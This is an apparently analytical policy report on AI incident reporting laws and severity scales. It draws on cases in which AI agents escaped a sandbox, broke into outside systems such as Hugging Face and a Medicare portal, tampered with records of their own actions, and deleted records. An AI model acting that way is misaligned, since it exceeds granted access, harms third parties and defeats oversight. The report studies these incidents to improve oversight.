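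That guidance concerns makers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Article 55 of the act covers the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sets no fixed number of days for reporting. The code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, as OpenAI has. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Commission has also published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less afraid of the "serious incident" label.

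None of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the organisation its model affected, so Philadelphia police and Services Australia would have had no right to be notified. Reports go to a state agency or to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. Data breach laws in all 50 US states do require companies to notify people, but only when certain personal information is exposed.

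### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four events on California's list, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

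The deception clause is a closer call because it does not require harm to anyone. The outside reviewers found that some agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests would not clearly apply. The clause would then apply only if the agents' behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute does not explain that phrase, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, so an official could reasonably have found that the behaviour met this condition. Snow gave his answer 16 days before the reviewers published their findings, and in mid-September the research organisation GovAI was still presenting it as the state's position.

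California lawmakers set the threshold in their AI law too high to cover incidents like the sandbox escape by OpenAI's models. KQED's headline, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, suggests instead that the models evaded the law.

In Europe, OpenAI filed a report on the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The attack fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on an internal research model that it never released, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules might not cover it.

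Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, in effect, that the Commission would not police testing itself but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) also considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

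Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as something a developer does to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The Commission's view fits the law's purpose better, since a rule that stops applying because a developer lost control of its model would excuse the worst failures. The other OpenAI models involved in the attack may also matter, if any of them was already on the market. No court has ruled on these questions.

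The two systems therefore have opposite gaps. California covers unreleased models, and its form has a line for incidents involving a company's internal use of a model, but it requires either grave harm or particularly dangerous deception. The EU covers less serious harm, at least for companies that sign the code, but may not cover a model until it is on the market. If an unreleased model attacks another company without injuring anybody, the incident can fall outside both systems.

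### Is the Commission investigating?

The standfirst of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced the requests and said the office had "started enforcing these rules". The summary mentions no formal proceeding and no findings against either company.

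"Investigating" is a fair everyday word for officials asking questions, but it could lead readers to believe that the Commission had opened a case. The requests do change the companies' position, because under the act the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering one with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. OpenAI and Anthropic could be vague in documents they volunteered without risking that fine.

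### The wiki and RubyGems

The events that caused less damage show how much discretion companies have. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

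A Commission spokesperson told the Brussels news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If OpenAI's account is right, there was probably nothing to report, and even the attempted intrusion that the researchers describe might not count if it did no serious harm.

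Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Euractiv wrote that it did not. But Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that a report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks by Regnier, who warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". A named official's confirmation is the better evidence, so OpenAI probably did file. The agents had used the wiki in the spring, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay".

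The Next Web also points out that nobody had shown measurable harm from the wiki incident, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied to it. If OpenAI filed anyway, it reported a relatively harmless event that it might not have had to disclose, while filing nothing on RubyGems. It may have become more cautious after the press found out about the wiki.

### Whether to widen the definitions

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September, begins from the fact that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and voluntary disclosures by AI firms. Reporting laws did not bring any of them to light. The brief recommends that lawmakers:

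- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
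- require companies to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two proposals would cover most of the events that current thresholds miss, including the Hugging Face attack, the RubyGems attempt and the agents' failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster. Whether an attack by a model injures anyone may depend on what the model happened to reach, so a law that requires reports only after an injury would leave the weakness unreported until someone is hurt.

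A wider definition would have changed some of this year's timelines more than others. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, faster than any of the states would require. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI had a written record by 12 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, but OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the roughly 55 days before OpenAI had that record. Tracing agents and preserving data would address that earlier delay, though these proposals are less eye-catching than reporting near misses.

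The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that officials would receive too many reports. On a broad reading, a model that works around a restriction without doing damage is a near miss, and a developer running thousands of agents could see this every day. When the EU's 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches took effect in 2018, the UK regulator received about 500 calls a week. Its deputy commissioner said that roughly a third came from organisations whose breach turned out not to need reporting, and staff had to spend time on each of them. A broad duty might also lead companies to look less hard for incidents, since they cannot report incidents they have not found.

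Wording would also regain some of its influence if officials received thousands of reports. They would have to choose which to read closely, and would probably choose based on the companies' own short descriptions. Services Australia staff did something similar when they handled OpenAI's email as a tip about a software flaw.

The objection applies more strongly to reporting every near miss than to covering incidents in testing. Lawmakers could use a trigger that is much easier to recognise, such as a model gaining or attempting unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not any harm followed. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare portal and the disputed attempt at RubyGems. It would exclude the many cases in which a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, and the false tip to Philadelphia police, because their website accepts messages from anybody.

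OpenAI has also called for tougher rules, asking California to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout model development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Penalties for soft wording

Reporting duties would achieve little if companies could meet them with misleading descriptions. The best US precedent for punishing such descriptions comes from cybersecurity. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to get into many customers' systems. On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced penalties totalling just under $7 million against four technology companies that had played down how the attack affected them.

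| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | described the risk of intrusions as hypothetical | it had suffered two, with gigabytes of data stolen | $4 million |
| Avaya | the intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | an intruder had been in its own systems | $995,000 |
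| Mimecast | disclosed the attack, but not what kind of code the intruder took or how many encrypted credentials it accessed | both facts | $990,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. In each case, the SEC's objection depended on a missing fact. Avaya's "limited number" may well have been accurate about the emails, but it misled because the sentence mentioned only the emails. Unisys presented something that had already happened as a possibility, a practice Allmendinger and colleagues also found in AI risk statements. The cases are therefore a precedent for punishing omissions that mild wording helps to hide, but they offer little support for fining a company that uses a euphemism while still disclosing the facts.

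Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of using hindsight to fault the companies over details that did not matter to investors, and warned that other companies would fill their filings with trivial incidents to protect themselves. This is the same over-reporting objection, but with penalties as the cause instead of a wide definition.

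Enforcement has since weakened. In July 2024, a federal judge had already dismissed most of the SEC's separate case against SolarWinds. The dismissed claims included those about how the company first announced the attack, which he found relied on hindsight. In December 2024 the SEC fined the bank Flagstar $3.55 million over its description of a different breach. Peirce and Uyeda's side gained control of the agency in January 2025, and in November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the SolarWinds case. The rules on misleading investors still stand, but a company deciding today how to describe an intrusion has less reason to fear the SEC than it did in 2024.

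State AI laws contain a narrower version of the same idea. California, New York and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three states exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's July explanation that its incidents were closer to an operational failure would probably qualify for the exemption, if it counted as a statement about catastrophic risk. The laws would not cover the phrase "sensitive form", because a false tip to the police is not a catastrophic risk.

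The FTC has wider power because it can pursue any company for deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella note that deceptive practices could include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether it is willing to treat the wording of an incident disclosure as deceptive.

### Federal moves in October 2026

In October the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also issued voluntary practices. Neither step is a statute, so neither gives a court a definition to apply or a penalty to impose, even though "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours. A company that considers an event a research question can still decide that it was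 not an incident.

Congress is considering a bill that would make companies report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight, whether or not harm results. California has the only US reporting law for frontier AI developers that is already in force.

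## What severity scales in other fields have achieved

The state laws on AI incidents require developers to describe an event but not to rate its severity. Nuclear regulators, air accident investigators, software security teams and hospitals have rated events for decades, on scales with a written definition for each level. The restaurant fire experiment suggested that a trusted rating can outweigh slanted wording. But a severity rating would do this only if different raters gave the same event the same level and readers knew what the level meant.

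### Nuclear events

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation counts as Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as Level 5, and Chernobyl as Level 7.

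Under the rules in IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the rater checks an event against three criteria and uses the highest result:

- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses people received or, for the worst accidents, the amount of radioactive material released.
- **Barriers and controls:** damage inside a major facility, such as a melted reactor core, even if nothing leaks out.
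- **Defence in depth:** the failure of safety measures, even if no harm followed. This criterion alone can't take an event above Level 3.

The rules rate the worst accidents by the amount of radioactive material released, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when a plant has failed disastrously. Each country rates its own events. Usually the plant's operator proposes a level and the regulator agrees to it.

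The hardest test of INES came on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Japanese regulator rated the accident at Level 4 the next day, Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. It made the last change because of new data about the radiation already released, not because conditions at the plant had worsened, according to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011). The regulator also replaced separate Level 5 ratings for three reactors with a single Level 7 rating for all three, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*.

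The public could easily have taken Fukushima's new Level 7 rating to mean that the accident was as bad as Chernobyl. The Japanese government's announcement, METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), put the release at about 10 percent of Chernobyl's. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) includes that figure in the story but not in the headline. If each level is ten times as severe as the last, a tenfold difference should separate the two accidents by a whole level, but INES stops at 7, so both got the same number. Kermisch and Labeau, in *Communicating about nuclear events* (2013), call Level 7 ill-defined and recommend a scale with no upper limit.

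No survey cited here measured what ordinary people understood. *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications* (Dalton, 2012) reports that Denis Flory, the IAEA's deputy director-general, told a conference that INES had not played its part as a communication tool during the Fukushima accident. The agency later drafted answers for officials to give in future accidents, including that Level 7 does not mean a high chance of deaths from cancer, because the level reflects the amount of radioactive material released and not the expected harm.

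IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) works out what rating the evidence supported in the first days at Fukushima. The loss of cooling already justified Level 3 for defence in depth. Damage to the reactors could have been rated anywhere from Level 0 to 5, and the release anywhere from 0 to 7. The overall rating was therefore somewhere between 3 and 7, so Level 4 was too precise for what anyone knew on the second day. The guidance suggests saying "at least Level 3" and, once it was clear that fuel had melted, "at least Level 5".

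The guidance is less clear about how long a rating should stay provisional. Its main text advises officials to aim for a final rating because revisions damage trust, but an annex says provisional ratings can continue for some time without loss of public confidence. The guidance also lists reaching a final rating within six months as good practice. Ten years after the accident, a booklet from Japan's Ministry of the Environment still described Fukushima's Level 7 rating as provisional.

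It is hard to credit INES with improving the response to nuclear accidents, because the IAEA tells countries not to use it to guide that response. Officials have to decide whether to evacuate people before they know how much radioactive material has escaped, whereas the rating is based on what has already happened.

### Aircraft accidents and near misses

Aviation grades severity with words instead of numbers. Annex 13 to the international aviation treaty, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, divides events into accidents, serious incidents and incidents. An accident is an event in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing.

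Annex 13 gives thresholds that can be checked against hospital records, unlike the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. The UK version, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), counts an injury as serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury. Most broken bones also count, but simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose do not. With thresholds like these, investigators should agree on whether a crash was an accident even if they disagree about how bad it was.

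A serious incident is harder to identify because it is a near miss. Annex 13 defines it as an event with "a high probability of an accident". The UK page's examples include a near collision that required a pilot to swerve and a cabin fire that the crew put out. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) reports that some states had treated ICAO's list of examples as a checklist, although it was never meant to be complete. It adds that countries may be investigating too few serious incidents, since few of the reports ICAO holds concern them.

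In 2020, ICAO added a method in which investigators first ask whether an event could credibly have become an accident, and then what defences remained to prevent one. They classify the event as a serious incident only if an accident was credible and few or no defences remained. They count only defences that worked or were still in place.

The Australian paper classes an engine failure in a single-engine plane as a serious incident if it happens over mountains, but only as an incident if it happens over an airfield where the pilot can land. Two aircraft that come too close are probably an incident if both had collision warning systems and the pilots followed the warnings. If they pass within 100 feet of each other before air traffic control notices, it is a serious incident. The paper also tells investigators to imagine the most realistic outcome instead of the worst one, since otherwise every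 event would be a potential catastrophe.

The method still requires judgment, and the paper gives no figures on how often two investigators reach the same answer. The method's main advantage is that an investigator can point to the defence that held, so someone who disagrees has something specific to dispute.

Another strength of Annex 13 is that it requires investigations to be independent, a standard that binds ICAO's members, according to Aviation Emergency Response Plan's *Information Air Accident Investigation Website*. It also separates finding a cause from assigning blame, which gives airlines less reason to argue about the label. The label directly affects the response, because Annex 13 calls for an investigation of any serious incident involving an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms. Flying has become much safer since ICAO adopted these rules, but aircraft, training and air traffic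 control have also improved, so nobody can say how much the definitions contributed.

Clear definitions also leave gaps. In aviation, an event counts as an accident or serious incident only if it happens between the time somebody boards a crewed aircraft to fly and the time everyone has left. *Definition of Accident Serious Incident*, by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives examples of important events that fall outside the definitions, including a fire at Heathrow in July 2013 on a parked Boeing 787 with nobody on board. The EU's AI rules may have a similar gap for models that are not yet on the market.

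### Software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. Software makers, security consultants and public databases all assign scores, and none is the single official rater.

In CVSS version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Four questions cover how easy an attack would be: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether another person has to do something. One covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls scope. The other three cover how badly the attack would affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the system.

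Each answer has a number, and the formula multiplies the four numbers for ease of attack. One of the four is 0.62 if the attack needs another person to act and 0.85 if it doesn't, so switching from the first answer to the second raises the ease-of-attack part of the score by 37 percent.

Raters can disagree about whether a flaw requires action by another person. In one common kind of flaw, an attacker plants code on a website that runs when someone visits the page. The CVSS documentation counts the visit as an action by another person, but some raters don't, because visiting a page is normal use of the site. The table shows the scores for such a flaw if the attacker needs no account and the attack does limited damage to the secrecy and accuracy of data.

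| | Damage stays in the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Another person must act | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| Nobody else must act | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally, each of whom scored four flaws. For one kind of flaw, 58 percent answered that another person must act. Agreement on this question was 0.02 by Finn's coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what random answers would produce. On scope, answers split about 60 to 40 for each of five flaws, and the coefficient stayed below 0.1. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

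Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated some of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them gave at least one flaw a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed. Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the raters had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Many of them seem to have been undecided both times.

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as contentious, and for the second survey they picked flaws that people had rated less consistently. Two of the four were weaknesses that some participants did not consider flaws at all. At work, 55 percent of participants always or often have colleagues review their scores. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, used mostly randomly chosen flaws and still found that 38 percent of ratings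 fell in a different severity band from the rating in the US government's database.

Years of experience with CVSS did not make raters more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered questions about what the documents say, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them. The guidance was also spread over three documents. In November 2023, FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0, which drops the scope question and distinguishes attacks that only need a user to visit a page from those that need a more deliberate action.

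Most survey participants still found CVSS useful, although 85 percent thought that scores differ between raters. Fifty-nine percent used the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, so inconsistent scores can lead staff to fix the wrong ones first. The survey did not measure how often this happens, or whether teams without CVSS choose any better.

### Medication errors

Many hospitals classify medication errors with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). NCC MERP's *Two Decades* traces the council back to a meeting of 15 organisations in July 1995. The categories in *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity* depend mainly on what happened to the patient.

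| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | circumstances that could cause an error |
| B | an error that did not reach the patient |
| C | reached the patient, no harm |
| D | the patient needed extra monitoring, no harm |
| E | temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | permanent harm |
| H | the patient needed treatment to stay alive |
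| I | death |

In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people who worked with a medication error database each classified 27 written scenarios. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81), and it rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six. In addition to the classification index, some participants had a paper or computer guide that led them through the choices, but this made no difference.

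*Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* reports lower agreement among three experts who classified 118 real errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding of sick children. At least two experts chose the same category for 85 errors (72 percent), but all three agreed on only 23 (20 percent). All 23 were in category C, so the experts were never unanimous that an error had harmed a child. Experts looking at a faulty prescription may have to guess how the patient fared, while a written scenario can include that information.

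Practicing together seems to improve agreement between raters more than a flowchart does. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classified the same patient records and then met to discuss their differences. They reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on potential severity before they began collecting data separately, and 1.0 a year later. There were only three reviewers, all on one research team, so agreement would probably be lower in a national system with thousands of raters.

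Rating by outcome also means that the same mistake can fall into very different categories. If a pharmacy dispenses a tenfold overdose, the error is category B if a nurse notices it in time and category I if it kills the patient. The index is useful for counting injuries, but a hospital that looked only at the worst categories would not learn about its most dangerous habits until someone had died. The false tip to Philadelphia police would rate roughly category C, which describes the harm fairly but not how badly the model behaved.

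There is also little evidence that the index improves care. The studies above measure whether raters agree. A useful scale needs that agreement, but agreement doesn't show that hospitals prevent more errors by using the scale.

### One number for several kinds of harm

A single rating has to combine things that people care about separately. INES uses the highest of three criteria, so averaging can't hide a serious failure on one of them. But events can then have the same level for different reasons. A Level 3 could mean that workers received high doses, or that nobody was hurt but the last safety system barely held. Kermisch and Labeau argue that combining criteria this way may not distinguish events well enough.

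CVSS combines its answers with a formula, and critics cited by Wunder and colleagues argue that nobody has justified it in theory or with data. They also object that the score ignores threats to human life, which matters for a flaw in a medical device. However, unlike a bare INES level, a CVSS score comes with a short code that lists the eight answers, so a reader who doubts a 7.2 can see which answers produced it and change them.

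### Pressure on the person who rates

Raters often have a stake in the result. The IAEA guidance warns that an operator may feel pressure to rate an event too low, and a regulator to rate it too high. The pressure grows when companies use the ratings to measure their own performance. According to the guidance, people spend a lot of time arguing over whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1, when the public only needs to know that it was not very significant.

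A rater can also decide on a score first and then pick answers that produce it. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study wanted a low score for a minor weakness and got it by answering that the attacker needed physical access to the machine, which plainly didn't fit. The scale's documents and formula didn't prevent this, and someone who saw only the score would not have known how the rater arrived at it.

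A second rater is the usual protection. In the hospital study *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, a second pharmacist reassessed each severity rating, and a third stepped in if the two could not agree. For nuclear events, the IAEA recommends that the regulator agree to every rating, even the lowest, and that operators have the rating done by staff who don't run the plant. Kermisch and Labeau go further, proposing that an independent agency with varied membership rate severe events. However, the operator usually knows most about what happened, and an outside rater needs time to learn the details.

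Another protection is to keep the duty to report separate from the severity rating. The IAEA lists this as good practice for nuclear regulators, since an operator that must report only events at Level 1 or above has a reason to rate an event Level 0. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took the same approach in rules due to take effect in 2023. Operators must report every kind of event on ICAO's list of examples, and the bureau then decides which were serious incidents. California's AI law, by contrast, leaves that kind of decision to the developer.

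## What a standard severity language for AI incidents would need

A useful severity scale for AI incidents would have levels that different people interpret the same way, and someone other than the developer would check the ratings. Three published proposals each supply part of this.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a reporting form designed for the OECD. Its 29 criteria were chosen from 88 candidates collected from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a register of product recalls. Seven are mandatory, including severity. Anybody can submit a report, including the company responsible, and the submitter rates the severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster, or writes in another answer. These terms come from the OECD's 2024 definitions, which do not define "serious". The date,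 the number of people affected and the name of the company are optional. The OECD planned to test the form by letting the public send reports to its incident monitor.

In *AI Incidents*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) listed what a mandatory report should contain. Their seven severity factors are how acute the harm was, how many people it reached, how long it lasted, how often it recurred, whether it fell unevenly on some group, whether the victims can recover their earlier position, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output. A rater can assess these one at a time, but the factors have no levels. Dixon and Frase left a rating scale to later work, so nobody can yet test whether raters agree.

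*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents the only one of the three proposals that its designers tried on real incidents. A rater works through eight criteria in sequence to decide whether an incident needs an international response, and the result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Some events, such as a developer losing control of its model, lead to "escalate" even if no harm has followed. Other incidents lead to "escalate" only if the harm reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) and spreads across borders. A near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere leads to "alert".

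Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, of which five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They did the rating themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The results also look shaky for two incidents, a flood of non-consensual sexual images made with Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users. According to the paper, both passed the severity test once the researchers had grouped many small harms together, but neither reached level 4 in any single category because the scale has no good description of distress or loss of dignity. The researchers seem to have escalated both because they judged them severe, which is reasonable, but the written levels did not produce that result.

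### A minimum set of fields

The cases in earlier sections suggest seven fields that every incident report should have.

| Field | What the report gives | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | losses, damage and exposed data, and whose they were | "limited impact" can hide a number that the company already has |
| Harm that could have followed | the most realistic worse outcome, and what prevented it | scales and laws that look only at outcomes miss dangerous near misses |
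| People or systems affected | a count, with its unit | "one of its models" and "700 agents" described the same attack |
| Reversibility | what somebody can restore, and how soon | Anthropic's July post did not mention that Claude had deleted records |
| Authority | whether the system did something nobody had permitted, and any sign that it recognised this | "unintended" fits both a slip and a deliberate intrusion |
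| Confidence in the cause | unknown, suspected or tested, with the evidence | OpenAI and Anthropic both published explanations that later evidence undermined |
| Dates | event, discovery, notification and correction | OpenAI's July post did not say when it had noticed the attack |

The first two fields have to be separate because they can differ widely. In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5, so a single rating would have been wrong about at least one of them.

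None of the three proposals has a separate field for authority, probably because their designers were thinking mostly of systems that give bad answers or make bad decisions. When an incident involves an agent, authority is often what an outside organisation most needs to know about. The false tip to Philadelphia police and the intrusion into the Medicare portal both did little harm, but only the intrusion involved entering a system closed to the public.

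The report should state the type of cause and how confident the company is in that explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three types. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understood its situation or decided what to do. Several types can contribute to one incident. Anthropic's July account of its security tests stressed a contextual factor, the open internet connection, and its September account stressed cognitive errors.

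Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and details of its tools. A company could call a cause "tested" only if it had examined this evidence and tried to reproduce the failure. An explanation that relies on the model's statements about its beliefs would count as "suspected".

Existing forms have too few dates. The OECD's has one, for the first known occurrence, and Dixon and Frase list a start and an end. Sidhu and colleagues' template includes the date of detection, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The template also records when the report reached the authorities. But the delay at issue in the Medicare case was in telling the affected organisation, and the template has no date for that. A correction date would show readers of an old notice whether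 it is still the company's view.

### Wording rules

Disclosures need prose as well as fields, because most people will read only a paragraph or a headline. Three rules would deal with the worst problems in the disclosures described earlier.

The first sentence of a disclosure should name both the AI system and the organisation running it, because either name alone leaves out part of what happened.

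Any percentage should appear with the number of failures and the total it came from, and that total should include only cases where the failure could have happened. Anthropic gave both numbers when it reported 6 runs out of 141,006, but its total included runs in which the failure could not have happened.

In a disclosure, a company should hedge each uncertain claim separately, instead of once at the top of the page, and should describe what it has searched whenever it uses the phrase "no evidence."

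Under these rules, OpenAI's first email to Services Australia might have read: "On 18 June, an AI agent run by OpenAI entered your Medicare statistics portal without permission and read internal files. We have not finished checking whether it took passwords or other credentials, so please change them now. We do not yet know why it did this." The agency could have acted on this email without a severity rating.

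### What a written anchor looks like

An anchor is a description or example that fixes what a level means. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) uses anchors to rate chatbots' answers to 200 real questions from patients. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much harm an answer could do if the patient acted on it, whether or not the answer is correct. The levels for instructions to start, stop or change a treatment are as follows.

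| Level | Example or description |
|---|---|
| 1 | try a saline rinse |
| 2 | take an antihistamine |
| 3 | start a prescription drug without a doctor's confirmation |
| 4 | change the dose of an existing prescription |
| 5 | stop taking insulin |

A rater judging an answer about blood pressure tablets can compare it with these examples without having to decide what "moderate" means. But the OECD's form gives only the names of the levels.

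Anchors did not guarantee agreement. Doshi had three AI models rate 1,200 answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, but it also works for more than two raters, and on an ordered scale it counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha for severity was 0.71 for doses, 0.66 for advice on how urgently to seek care and 0.53 for treatment instructions, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for mentions of high-risk drugs.

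Doshi attributes the two low figures to categories that require clinical judgment, though both categories had detailed rules. There was a published list of high-risk drugs, and a claim counted as overconfident only if no approved hedge, such as "may", appeared in the same or a neighbouring sentence. But raters still had to decide whether an answer mentioned a drug as background or as part of an instruction. A severity scale for incidents will have the same problem with a word like "unauthorised", because a list of words can't settle how a writer is using them. Doshi's raters were all AI models, and a comparison with clinicians was still under way.

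### Two incidents rated

The anchors in the next table are illustrative, and no organisation uses them. Levels 2 and 4 are for cases that fall between two descriptions, and 0 means the field does not apply.

| Field | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done, and harm that could have followed | a nuisance or a few hours' repairs | an injury that needs treatment, or serious loss or exposure of an organisation's data | a death, or lasting harm to people across a country |
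| People or systems affected | one organisation, or up to ten people | thousands of people | millions of people |
| Reversibility | repairs take days | repairs take months or remain partial | nobody can undo the harm |
| Authority | the system exceeded its instructions inside a system it was allowed to use | it entered or changed somebody else's system without permission | it did so against an explicit order, or hid what it did |

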